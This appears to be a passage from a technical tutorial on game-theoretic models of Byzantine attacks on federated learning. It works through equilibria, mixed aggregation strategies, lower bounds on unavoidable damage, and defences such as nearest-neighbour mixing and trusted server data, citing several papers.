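"Nobody attacks" is a Nash equilibrium, because a client that attacks alone doesn't move the median and loses 0.02. "All attack" is also an equilibrium, because a client that goes back to reporting honestly avoids the 0.02 loss but its payoff still falls from 0.18 to 0.10. Two clients attacking is not an equilibrium, because the third does better by joining them.

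There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each client attacks with a probability of about 11%. If a client thinks each of the others is more likely than this to attack, its best choice is to attack too.

The single adversary compares its payoffs from attacking with zero, one, two or three clients, which are 0, −0.02, 0.06 and 0.14, and orders all three to attack. Separate clients have more than one equilibrium, so an analysis of them could predict no damage when a single adversary would cause damage of 0.2.

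Both pure equilibria remain even if the clients share the damage equally instead of each valuing all of it, because each client then gets about 0.047 when all attack and about 0.033 if it drops out.

### Deviations by one client and by a group

The two models differ because a Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. When three separate clients have two options each and none is attacking, there are three such changes, one per client, and none benefits the client that makes it. A single owner of all three can also change two or three clients together, which makes seven possible changes. With ten possible updates per client, there are 27 changes for separate clients and 999 for a single owner. Each joint change is an ordinary move for the single owner, so the server has to withstand all of them.

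A single adversary can also coordinate its clients' random choices to make the direction of the attack unpredictable. If it tosses one coin to decide whether all three clients send −10 or +10, the median always moves by 0.2. If each client tosses its own coin, all three send the same value only a quarter of the time. Otherwise the median moves by 0.1, so the average shift drops to 0.125.

Strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, treats the clients as separate players but accounts for joint changes of strategy. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can change their strategies together so that every member gains. "All attack" is a strong equilibrium, but "nobody attacks" is not, because two clients who attack together get 0.08 each instead of nothing. In this example, strong equilibrium therefore leads to the same prediction as the single adversary.

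A strong equilibrium among separate clients can differ from a single adversary's choice when one client would have to give up some of its own payoff. Let the three clients share the damage equally, and raise the cost of attacking to 0.05 for one of them, perhaps because its owner monitors it closely. Suppose the other two attack. The closely monitored client gets 0.033 by staying truthful and would get only 0.017 by joining them. No group that includes this client can make it better off, and the other two cannot raise their payoffs by changing their actions, so this is a strong equilibrium with damage of 0.1. A single adversary would make the third client attack as well, because the adversary's total payoff would rise from 0.06 to 0.11. Separate clients could reach the same result if the other two compensated the third.

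Strong equilibria also often fail to exist. The prisoner's dilemma has none, because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual betrayal and both players would gain if they switched to cooperating together. The minimax theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium between the server and one adversary if both have finitely many moves. This is a good reason to use the two-player model when the server needs a guarantee against coordinated clients.

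### When full coordination is too pessimistic

Directing many devices at once is hard. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) cite earlier estimates that a successful attack needs about 20% of the clients. In a system of a million phones, that means 200,000 devices, which would have to exchange information while phones keep joining and leaving. Firewalls might detect the traffic, and the attack could fail if someone found the server issuing the commands. Mouri and colleagues also consider coordinated attacks unrealistic among hospitals or companies, since the attacker would have to break into several well-guarded networks.

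The argument is weaker when an attacker can register fake clients, because one person can run many of them on emulators at low cost and controls them all from the start. Whether this works depends on how well the server verifies its clients.

Coordination also doesn't always require communication. Mouri and colleagues call an attack non-collusive if a compromised client shares no information with the others, or with a command server, while it prepares its update. The clients may still run the same malware, written in advance. If the malware makes each client send −10, the median in the seven-client example moves by the full 0.2, even though the clients exchange no messages. By contrast, the client that sent −19.12 had to know what all the others were sending.

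Clients like these are still best modelled as one adversary, because one person chose the plan for all of them. But each client can act only on what it sees locally. This leaves the adversary with fewer moves than a fully coordinated one, so it can do no more damage.

The single-adversary model fits worse when the compromised clients have different goals. *Power to the Clients* (2025) studies "dictator" clients, each of which tries to preserve its own contribution to the trained model and erase everyone else's. Several dictators may work together, fight each other or pretend to cooperate. If one compromised client in the seven-client example sends −10, another sends +10 and the third tells the truth, the attacks cancel out and the median stays at 1.0. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method* has one group of compromised clients planting a backdoor while another tries to ruin the model, which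 would make the backdoor worthless if it succeeded. Some false updates have no purpose, and Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues also count clients with network failures or power cuts as Byzantine.

A rule that withstands full coordination also withstands these cases if damage is defined the same way in all of them, but preparing for many compromised clients weakens the guarantee when there are only a few. Chen and colleagues show that if a rule is designed for up to F compromised clients and only f are present, its κ is at least F/(n − f − F). With 20 clients, two of them compromised, this lower limit is 0.125 for a server that prepares for two and 0.8 for one that prepares for eight.

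## Why the equilibrium is mixed, and what it predicts

A server that always uses the same rule will eventually face an attack built for that rule. It can switch to a rule that works better against that attack, but the adversary can then change its attack too. A pure equilibrium is a pair of one rule and one attack in which no other attack would do more harm against that rule, and no other rule would reduce the harm from that attack. Many pools contain no such pair.

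### How the cycle arises

In the earlier example, four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, and one compromised client sends either −14.4 or 0.75. Here the server chooses between the plain average and Krum, and damage is the distance between the combined update and the honest average of 1.1.

| | Adversary sends −14.4 | Adversary sends 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.10 | 0.07 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.30 |

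If the server always averages, the adversary sends −14.4. The server then prefers Krum, but against Krum the adversary does better by sending 0.75. Against 0.75, the server prefers the plain average again. In every cell of the table, one of the two players would rather switch.

The same thing happens with real models. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues trained image classifiers with twelve clients, two of them compromised. Their adversary averaged the honest updates, multiplied the average by −ε and sent the result. A small ε, such as 0.1, harmed Krum, and a large one, such as 10, harmed the median. Krum rejects distant updates, so a false update has to stay close to the honest ones to be accepted. The median shifts furthest when the false values lie beyond all the honest ones, which in most positions takes a large update. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues also cite theorems that put an upper limit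 on the size of an attack tailored to Krum and a lower limit on the size of one tailored to the median.

They conclude that each rule may have an attack that defeats it, but that no one attack defeats them all. This makes cycles likely but doesn't prove that every pool has one. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the median failed under both the small and the large ε, so switching to it from Krum would have helped little.

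### Pools with a saddle point

The server in the five-client example could also use the median, which returns 1.0 against both attacks, so the damage is 0.10 either way. If the server always uses the median and the adversary always sends −14.4, neither can gain by switching. No number the adversary could send would move the median more than 0.10 from the honest average, and the plain average and Krum do no better than 0.10 against −14.4.

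A cell like this is called a saddle point. Its number is the largest in its row and the smallest in its column, counting ties. With a single rule, the server can guarantee that damage is no more than the smallest of the row maximums. A table has a saddle point exactly when this value equals the largest of the column minimums. With the median in the pool, both are 0.10. Without it, they are 0.30 and 0.10.

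The server therefore doesn't need to randomise if one rule in its pool is good enough. A pure equilibrium can also exist when the players choose from a continuous range. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, the adversary chooses how strongly to poison each client and the server chooses how sharply poisoning lowers a client's score. The existence proof assumes that both ranges are closed, bounded and without gaps, and that the adversary's payoff has no dips between its high points. The resulting saddle point is an equilibrium of a simplified game, and only an approximate equilibrium of the original.

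### Solving a game without a saddle point

The numbers in the next table are invented. Read each one as the share of a normal round's progress that the attack destroys.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Rule 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The server's best fixed rule is rule 2, which keeps damage to at most 0.7, while the adversary's best fixed attack is A, which guarantees damage of at least 0.3. These values differ, so the game has no pure-strategy saddle point.

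Let the server use rule 1 with probability p. The expected damage is

under attack A: 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p
under attack B: 0.2p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.5p

Raising p makes attack A more harmful and attack B less harmful. The larger of the two expected damages is smallest where they are equal, which gives 1.1p = 0.4, so p = 4/11, or about 36%. Both attacks then cause an expected damage of 0.3 + 0.6 × 4/11, or about 0.518.

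Suppose the adversary uses A with probability q. The average damage is then 0.2 + 0.7q under rule 1 and 0.7 − 0.4q under rule 2. These are equal at q = 5/11, about 45%, where both are again 0.518. The server can guarantee average damage of at most 0.518 and the adversary can guarantee at least 0.518, so this is the value of the game.

For any two-by-two table in which rule 1 suffers a from A and b from B, and rule 2 suffers c and d, the solution is

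p = (d − c)/(a − b − c + d)
q = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d)
value = (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d)

provided that a and d are both larger than b and c. In other words, each rule must have an attack that hurts it most, and the other rule must cope better with that attack.

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) reaches a similar condition in the neighbouring field of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a trained classifier gets them wrong. Its game has a unique equilibrium in which both sides randomise, but only when the formulas give probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. In other cases the attacker may attack every time.

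Here is how the server's options compare in the invented table.

| Server's strategy | Damage under A | Damage under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rule 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Always rule 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Each rule half the time | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Rule 1 with probability 4/11 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.518 |

The server doesn't have to set p to exactly 4/11, because any p between 0 and 2/3 has a lower worst case than the best fixed rule. This is encouraging for Xie and colleagues' RobustTailor, which has to estimate the table before choosing the probabilities.

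MixTailor draws every rule in its pool with equal probability. That works here, but it can fail when the pool contains bad rules. If we add a rule 3 that suffers 0.9 from both attacks, an even draw suffers 0.7 under A and 0.6 under B, and the server would do at least as well by always using rule 2. The equilibrium gives rule 3 no weight, so the value stays at 0.518.

### Order and information

The same table gives quite different results depending on what each player knows when it moves.

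| What the players know | Server's best strategy | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary sees the rule before attacking | Always rule 2 | 0.7 |
| The adversary knows the probabilities but not the draw | Rule 1 with probability 4/11 | 0.518 |
| The server sees the attack before choosing a rule | Rule 2 against A, rule 1 against B | 0.3 |

If the adversary can see which rule the server has picked, it uses A against rule 1 and B against rule 2. Randomising then hurts the server. With the 4/11 mix, the damage would be 0.9 in 4 rounds out of 11 and 0.7 in the rest, or about 0.77 on average, compared with 0.7 if the server always used rule 2.

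An occasional leak is less serious. Suppose the adversary learns the draw in a fraction ℓ of the rounds and the server can't tell which. Raising p from 0 towards 4/11 lowers the damage by 0.5 per unit of p in rounds without a leak and raises it by 0.2 in rounds with one. The 4/11 mix therefore remains the best strategy as long as 0.5(1 − ℓ) > 0.2ℓ, or ℓ < 5/7. If the draw leaks more often than that, the server should always use rule 2.

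The adversary can often work out which rule the server drew after the round, because it knows all the updates and its clients receive the new model. This doesn't help it in the next round if the server makes an independent draw each time. A server that alternated between rules in a fixed pattern, using rule 1 in 4 of every 11 rounds, would use each rule at the right frequency, but that would not protect it once the adversary spotted the pattern.

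The server can achieve the 0.3 only if it recognises the attack from the updates alone. A procedure that did this would be a third rule in the pool and would be open to attacks of its own, perhaps one that looks like A but has the effect of B.

These differences matter when reading experiments. In the standard test, according to Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, the attack is decided in advance and the server then applies a rule to counter it. This favours fixed rules, as in the last row of the table. They consider the test hardly realistic, because a real attacker would eventually learn the rule. However, *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that attacks often assume detailed knowledge of the honest updates or the server's rule, and that some researchers therefore think their severity has been overstated. In the invented table, changing the test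 moves the damage from 0.3 to 0.7, even though the rules and attacks stay the same.

### Why the server can commit first

The server can announce its probabilities without doing worse. At p = 4/11, both attacks cause the same expected damage, 0.518, so the adversary gains nothing from knowing the probabilities.

Keeping the probabilities secret wouldn't improve the server's guarantee. An adversary that knows only the table can use A with probability 5/11, and the damage is then 0.518 whichever rule the server draws. The server can therefore publish its code, pool and probabilities as long as the draws stay secret. Cryptographers similarly publish an encryption method and protect only the key.

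The argument relies on the game being zero-sum, which backdoor games usually are not. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies commitment over many rounds, where the model in one round also affects the damage in later rounds.

### Predictions about both players

The most obvious prediction is that both players randomise, but for different reasons. The server randomises because any fixed rule in the example would expose it to damage of at least 0.7. Once the server has committed to the 4/11 mix, the adversary does 0.518 damage whether it uses A, B or any mixture of them. It randomises only to stop the server from adapting. If it used A every round and the server noticed, the server could switch to rule 2 and cut the damage to 0.3.

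An experiment by Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues fits this. An adversary that chose at random between the small and the large ε was less effective than an attack tailored to one particular rule. An adversary gains nothing by randomising against a fixed rule. In the invented table, a server that always uses rule 1 suffers 0.9 from A but only 0.518 from the adversary's equilibrium mix. The paper's other explanation is that an attack has to continue for several consecutive rounds to be effective, which a single-round game can't represent.

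As in the inspection game, each player's probabilities make the other indifferent among the moves it uses. One odd consequence is that the adversary may use an attack less often when it becomes more harmful. If the damage attack A does to rule 1 rises from 0.9 to 1.0, the server uses rule 1 less (p falls from 4/11 to 1/3). The adversary also uses A less (q falls from 5/11 to 5/12), because it has to make rule 1 attractive enough for the server to keep using it. The value rises only from 0.518 to 0.533.

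A rule that looks weak on its own may keep positive weight in the equilibrium. Rule 1 has a higher worst case than rule 2 and a higher average over the two attacks, 0.55 against 0.5. A server that ranked its rules by either measure would discard rule 1 and then suffer 0.7 from attack B. Rule 1 keeps its weight because it does well against attack B, which rule 2 handles badly.

In a finite payoff table, the server always has an optimal mix that uses no more rules than there are attacks, however large its pool. For example, a server with 64 rules facing two attacks needs at most two of those rules, but it has to know which two.

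The mix is also never the best defence against any single attack. Under A it suffers 0.518, compared with 0.3 for rule 2 and 0.9 for rule 1. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues saw this pattern when they tested MixTailor. Under each attack, it did better than the worst rule in the pool but worse than some other rule. A benchmark that ranks defences separately for each attack will therefore tend to rank some fixed rule first, even where the mix has the best worst case.

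### Limits of the guarantee

The damage of 0.518 is an average over the server's draws. If the adversary uses A, the damage in any one round is either 0.9 or 0.3. Over 100 rounds, the average will usually fall within about 0.06 of 0.518, which is good enough when no single round matters much. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues consider only that case and leave to future work attacks that can do serious harm in one round.

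The guarantee also covers only the attacks in the table. Suppose the adversary finds an attack C that does 0.6 to rule 1 and 0.8 to rule 2. Against the 4/11 mix, C does

0.6 × 4/11 + 0.8 × 7/11 ≈ 0.727

which is more than the 0.7 that the server thought was the worst case for rule 2 alone. Once the server knows about C, its best strategy is to use rule 1 with probability 5/8, and the value rises to 0.675. Rule 1, which had looked like the weaker of the two, now gets most of the weight.

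Adding an attack to the table never lowers the value, and adding a rule never raises it. A table with many rules and few attacks is therefore likely to make the server look safer than it is.

Researchers could fill such a table with measurements, for example by using the software library by González and colleagues to run every combination of rule and attack and record the loss of accuracy. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) does something similar for adversarial examples. It selects a set of leading attacks and defences, puts them in a finite zero-sum table, and solves the table by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The solution is exact for the table but only approximate for the original game, because the attacker can choose moves that are not in the table.

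### When there are infinitely many attacks

Von Neumann's theorem does not cover an adversary that can send any vector. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended the theorem to games in which the players choose from compact sets and the payoff is continuous. A set of vectors is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. A payoff is continuous if small enough changes in the players' moves change the payoff by as little as we like.

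If updates can be any size, the set of possible updates is not compact. The adversary can then move the plain average arbitrarily far from the honest average, so if the server uses the plain average with any positive probability, the expected distance from the honest average is unbounded. The server can keep positive weight on a weak rule only if that rule's error is bounded, which it can ensure by clipping long updates.

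Continuity is harder to guarantee because Krum selects one of the updates it receives. In the five-client example, if the compromised client sends a number x a little below 0.8, the update 1.0 has a score of 0.05 and the update 0.8 has a score of (0.8 − x)² + 0.04. The second score is below 0.05 only if x is above 0.7. As x rises past 0.7, Krum's output jumps from 1.0 to 0.8, and the damage jumps from 0.1 to 0.3.

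Such a jump can leave the adversary without a best attack. Suppose the server clips all numbers to the range from 0 to 2, uses Krum half the time and the plain average the other half, and chooses the larger update if two scores tie. The adversary needs x above 0.7 to fool Krum, but otherwise wants x as low as possible to drag down the average.

| x | Damage under Krum | Damage under plain average | Expected damage |
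|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.070 | 0.185 |
| 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.189 |
| 0.701 | 0.30 | 0.0798 | 0.1899 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.090 |

It can get as close to 0.19 as it likes but never reach it. Glicksberg's theorem does not apply to this game.

The game still has a value, because the pool of rules is finite and clipping limits the damage. With two rules, each attack can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the damage it does under each rule. The adversary can reach any weighted average of these points by randomising. The set of these averages is convex and bounded, and adding its boundary makes it compact. A general form of the minimax theorem then gives a value and a mix for the server that guarantees it. The adversary may only be able to approach the value, since a point on the boundary need not correspond to a real attack. The same argument works for any finite number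 of rules. It does not cover games in which both players choose from a continuum, such as Sion and Wolfe's example of a game without a value.

### What the adversarial-examples game adds

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, studied whether mixed equilibria exist in a game where the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker shifts the inputs. In their small example, the inputs lie on a line. Half are at 0 and belong to one class, and the other half are split between −1 and 1 and belong to another. The attacker can move each input by at most 1, and the defender has two classifiers. If the defender always uses the same one, the attacker can cause an error on every input. If the defender uses each half the time, the error rate falls to 3/4. If the attacker always moves the inputs at 0 the same way, a defender who knows this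 can reduce the rate to 1/2. When the attacker also randomises the direction, the rate stays at 3/4 and neither side can improve on it. The error rates of 1, 3/4 and 1/2 correspond to 0.7, 0.518 and 0.3 in the damage table.

They prove that the order of moves makes no difference in their game once both sides may randomise, even with infinitely many classifiers. Approximate equilibria therefore always exist, and an exact one exists if the number of classifiers is finite. The proof assumes that the attacker alters each input separately and within a fixed distance, and that the loss is bounded and never drops at a single point. Krum's damage does drop this way, at x = 0.7. In federated learning, one rule combines the false updates with the honest ones, so the theorem is a useful comparison but does not prove anything about the game between server and adversary.

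Meunier and colleagues also show that the defender doesn't need to randomise if the loss is convex and the defender can blend its classifiers freely. By the same reasoning, a server could run all its rules and average their outputs instead of drawing one rule at random. If damage is the squared distance from the honest average, averaging the outputs never does worse than the expected result of the random draw. In the five-client example with x = −14.4, the plain average gives −2.00 and Krum gives 1.00. Their midpoint is −0.50, and its squared distance from the honest average of 1.1 is 2.56. Drawing one of the two at random gives an expected squared distance of 4.81. Averaging the outputs also needs no secret draw, although the server has to compute every rule in every round.

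A different measure of damage can reverse the comparison. If all that matters is whether the model moves in the wrong direction, the midpoint of −0.50 moves it the wrong way every time, while a random draw does so only half the time. Meunier and colleagues face the same difficulty, because a classifier's error rate is not convex and earlier work has shown that no convex loss is a good substitute for it under attack. The case for randomising is therefore strongest when a round either fails or succeeds, and weakest when damage grows steadily with the size of the error.

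## Damage that no server strategy can prevent

Adding a rule to the server's pool never raises the value of the game, but even a large pool cannot guarantee zero damage. A guarantee has to hold for every set of honest updates that could lie behind the reports, and compromised clients can exploit this by imitating honest clients with unusual data. In the five-client example, a rule that always returns 1.1 would eliminate the damage, but the server would have to know the honest average already to pick that rule.

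### The same reports in two worlds

Ten clients report on a model with a single weight, and the server knows that three of them are compromised. Seven clients send 0 and three send 1. If the compromised clients sent the 1s, then all the honest clients sent 0, and the honest average is 0. But the clients that sent 1 may be honest hospitals with unusual patients, and the compromised clients may be among the seven that sent 0. The honest clients then sent four 0s and three 1s, which average 3/7, or about 0.43.

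The server sees the same ten numbers in both worlds. Whatever number U it returns, the triangle inequality gives

|U − 0| + |U − 3/7| ≥ 3/7

because going from 0 to 3/7 by way of U can't be shorter than going directly. At least one of the two errors is therefore 3/14 or more, about 0.214.

The server can't avoid this error by randomising. Its probabilities can depend only on the reports, which are the same in both worlds, so it draws from the same distribution in both. The inequality holds for every number the server might draw, so it also holds for the average over the draws, and the expected error is at least 3/14 in at least one world.

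| Server's strategy | Expected error if the honest average is 0 | Expected error if it is 3/7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0.429 |
| Plain average | 0.300 | 0.129 |
| Plain average with probability 5/7, otherwise median | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Always return 3/14 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

If the adversary could choose the world, it could pick one of the two by a fair coin toss and keep the expected error at 3/14 or more, so 3/14 is the value of this small game. In practice, the adversary doesn't choose the honest clients' data. A server with good reason to think one world is more likely can favour it and lower its average error, but its guarantee in the other world is then weaker.

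### Copying an honest client

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this kind of imitation into an attack. The compromised clients all pick one honest client and copy its update in every round. The server can't filter out the copies because they are identical to the original. The table gives the accuracy of the trained model when five of 25 clients did this. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

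| Aggregation rule | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |

The robust rules do worse than the plain average here because they favour whatever most clients agree on, and the copies count as extra agreement with one client. The rules can fail even without an attack. Karimireddy and colleagues also trained on handwritten digits with no compromised clients, making some digits much rarer than others and giving the clients different data. The median reached 80.4% accuracy, against 98.8% for the plain average, because it had learned only the most common digits.

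### How a limit on heterogeneity lowers the floor

The floor of 3/14 depends on honest clients' updates being able to be as far apart as 0 and 1. Suppose the server knows that the spread of the honest updates, their mean squared distance from their own average, is at most G². Four honest 0s and three honest 1s have a spread of 12/49, about 0.245. If G² is 0.01, this combination is impossible, and the server can safely discard the 1s.

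To stay believable, the three unusual reports would have to be closer to the rest. If they are z instead of 1, the spread in the mixed world is (12/49)z², which is at most 0.01 when z is no more than about 0.2. The possible honest averages are then 0 and 3z/7, so at z = 0.2 the floor falls from 0.214 to about 0.043.

The same calculation for n clients, f of them compromised, gives

lowest possible worst-case error ≥ (G/2) · √(f/(n − 2f))

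With ten clients, this comes to 0.18G for one compromised client, 0.29G for two, 0.43G for three and 0.71G for four.

When the adversary controls five of ten clients, the damage has no limit. Suppose five clients send 0 and five send z. Even a server that knows honest clients send identical updates (G = 0) can't tell which group is honest, because the updates within each group are identical. Whatever estimate it chooses will be off by at least z/2 in one of the two cases, and z can be arbitrarily large. Only information that doesn't come from the clients can help.

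### Bounds for a whole training run

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) proves that a server can't, in general, find out which clients are lying by watching them over many rounds. In the proof, n − f clients have a loss function that is lowest at one model and f clients have one that is lowest at another. Compromised clients follow the server's instructions exactly but use a false loss function. The server therefore receives the same messages in every round whether the f clients are compromised or are honest and have a different loss function.

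They measure the remaining error by the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient at the final model, which would be zero if training had fully succeeded. If an algorithm guarantees that this is at most ε, then

ε ≥ ¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G²

This is the square of the floor for a single round. The result covers smooth loss functions, whose gradients change only gradually, and assumes the honest clients' gradients have a spread of at most G² at every possible model.

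Allouah and colleagues also prove how well a server can do. They introduced the (f, κ)-robustness that Chen and colleagues later used, in which a rule's squared error is at most κ times the spread of the honest updates. After T rounds with such a rule,

squared gradient ≤ 4κG² + 4L · (starting loss − lowest possible loss)/T

where L measures how quickly the gradients can change and the learning rate is 1/L. Every client must take part in every round, and the honest ones must compute gradients on all their data. If they use random samples of it instead, a similar bound holds on average.

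More training shrinks the last term but leaves 4κG² unchanged, so the server benefits from a rule with a small κ. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.75 in the ten-client example. Krum and both kinds of median often have a κ far above this lower bound. For example, suppose one of 21 clients is compromised. Ten honest clients send −1 and ten send +1, so their average is 0 and their spread is 1. The compromised client sends +1, which makes the median 1. The median's κ is therefore at least 1, while the lower bound is 1/19, about 0.05.

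### Nearest-neighbour mixing

The remedy in *Fixing by Mixing* is to replace each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself, before the server applies its usual rule. In the 21-client example, each −1 becomes the average of ten −1s and ten +1s, which is 0. Each +1 becomes the average of eleven +1s and nine −1s, which is 0.1. The median of the mixed updates is 0.1, so the error is a tenth of what it was.

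Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's κ to at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

This reduces the remaining error of Krum and both medians to the order of (f/n)G², the same order as the lower bound, provided that f stays a fixed proportion below n/2.

The upper and lower bounds match only if we ignore constant factors. With one compromised client among 21, the guarantee for the median with mixing allows a squared gradient of about 8.7G², while the lower bound is about 0.013G². The trimmed mean has a guarantee of about 1.3G² even without mixing. The server therefore knows from the theory how its error changes with f and G, but only roughly how large that error is.

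Karimireddy and colleagues had earlier proposed bucketing, which averages the clients' updates in small random groups before applying the rule. It also achieves the right order, but only on average over the random groupings. An unlucky grouping can leave the honest updates as scattered as before, and one compromised client can corrupt a whole group's average.

Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on handwritten digits spread very unevenly over 17 clients, four of which were compromised. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks.

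| Aggregation rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Training without an attack reached 98.0%. Mixing had the best worst-case result with every rule, but not the best result under every attack. Under one attack, for example, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing.

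Mixing can't reduce the damage below the floor either. In the ten-client example, it leaves each 0 unchanged and turns each 1 into 3/7. These two values are the honest clients' averages in the two worlds, and the server still can't tell which one is right.

### Differences that training can remove

A fixed limit G on the spread is a strong assumption. Suppose two honest clients fit a line through the origin with slope θ. One has the data point (1, 0) and the other has (2, 0). If the loss is half the squared error, their gradients are θ and 4θ. The gap between them grows without limit as θ grows, so no value of G bounds the spread for every model.

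*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) therefore uses a condition with two numbers, G and B. It limits the spread to G² plus the product of B² and the squared length of the average gradient. In the two-client example, the spread is always 36% of the squared average gradient, so G can be 0 and B² is 0.36. Both clients' losses are lowest at θ = 0, so the difference between their gradients shrinks to zero as training approaches that point.

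The minimum damage can fall to zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach an exact optimum despite compromised clients if heterogeneity is mild or the model is overparameterised, meaning flexible enough to fit all the honest clients' data at once. The remaining harm comes from honest clients whose data would still be best fitted by different models at the end of training.

### Learning and exposure to manipulation

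Raynal and Troncoso argue that any filter that lets participants learn from each other also lets an adversary manipulate them. They ask whether a participant with some data of its own could recognise harmful updates, and whether it could train a good model alone. For distance-based filters, they argue that a participant with a perfect filter would not need the others, because it could build a good model by generating random updates and keeping those that pass. This would be too slow to be practical, but it means that anyone who knows enough to filter perfectly also knows enough to train the model.

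Other filters test how a model behaves on sample inputs. The better a participant's data represents the whole task, the better it can both filter updates this way and train alone. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a participant with 10% of the training data accepted about a third of the harmful updates. With more data it filtered better but had less to learn from others. Raynal and Troncoso found the same pattern when a server did the filtering.

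They also tested a filter without a server, in which each participant clips the others' updates to within a distance δ of its own. Two of the 20 participants were compromised and tried to push every weight in the model to 0. With δ = 0.5, the attack progressed slowly, but honest participants learned nothing in 50 rounds even when nobody attacked. With δ = 5, they learned quickly, but under attack their models ended up close to the adversary's target.

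Average accuracy can hide such a takeover. In a diabetes-prediction task with two of ten participants compromised, the attacked models learned to answer "no diabetes" for every patient. Their error rate still settled at 32%, as good as the best result in the study that Raynal and Troncoso were reproducing.

The theorems, which come with proof sketches, are less worrying if the server only has to limit the harm. In the ten-client example, the server can't identify any compromised client but can keep its expected error to 3/14. Raynal and Troncoso also warn that small manipulations add up over many rounds, but under the assumptions of Allouah and colleagues, the remaining gradient stays bounded no matter how long training lasts.

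Checking a model can take much less data than training one. A server might need many thousands of examples to train a good model, but it can usually measure a model's accuracy to within about three percentage points with 900 representative test examples. Such a check can still miss rare failures, including backdoors.

### Trusted data at the server

A server's own data can help when half the clients are compromised, even if it gives only a rough estimate. Suppose the honest clients all send 0, the compromised ones all send 10, and the server's estimate is off by at most 1. The server can rule out 10 and return 0, which is probably better than its own estimate.

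An adversary that knew the server's estimate could do more damage. If the estimate is 1, the compromised clients can send 2. Both groups of clients are then equally far from the estimate, so the server cannot use it to tell which group is honest, and its error is at least 1 in one of the two worlds. The server could have guaranteed an error of at most 1 by keeping its estimate and ignoring the clients. So when half the clients are compromised, trusted data makes the clients useful again against crude attacks, but in the worst case they add nothing to what the server already knew.

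Several defences use trusted data to score updates. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own. *FedGuard* (2025), which proposes another defence that uses trusted data, describes FLTrust as effective even when more than half the clients are malicious. RobustTailor also uses data at the server, but to simulate attacks.

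*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that needs only a trusted server and one honest client. The server measures the loss of each client's model on the server's own data, divides the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages the models in the low-loss group. The server doesn't need to know f, the number of clients the adversary controls.

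Part of Kritharakis and colleagues' argument covers a simpler version of their method that keeps only the model with the lowest measured loss. If the server can use its data to measure every model's loss to within 0.05, the chosen model's true loss is at most 0.10 above the average for the honest clients' models. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the server's data reflects true loss. They also assume that the clients have similar data and that the attackers act independently, so their experiments don't test a coordinated adversary.

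*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) allows the clients' data to differ and uses much poorer data at the server. For recognising handwritten letters and digits, the server had 900 images generated from a cursive font. For CIFAR-10, it had 900 photographs from another collection that contained no frogs, one of the ten classes. The server filters the updates, takes the geometric median of the rest, limits its length and then trains the model a little further on its own data. This method improved accuracy considerably, in some cases even with more than half the clients compromised.

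Mai and colleagues call their method heuristic. The compromised clients in their experiments reversed their updates or trained on wrong labels, and did not adapt to the filter. A tailored attack could exploit gaps in the server's data. If the server had no photographs of frogs, for example, its loss might hardly change when compromised clients taught the model to mistake frogs for cats.

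## Randomised aggregation and the simulated game

MixTailor, the method of Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, needs no trusted data because it chooses every rule in the pool with equal probability. To choose better probabilities, a server must first estimate the damage table, which RobustTailor does by simulation.

### How many rules an attack may defeat

In each round, the server waits for all n updates, then picks one of its M rules uniformly at random and applies it. Because it runs only one rule per round, MixTailor takes about as much computation as a fixed rule.

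The aim is a combined update that has a positive inner product with the true gradient on average over the draw. Suppose an attack defeats q of the M rules. A defeated rule returns an update whose average has length at most λ, and the true gradient has length at most L, so their inner product is no worse than −λL. Every other rule keeps an inner product of at least β. The average over the pool is then at least

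((M − q)·β − q·λL)/M

which is positive when

M/q > 1 + λL/β

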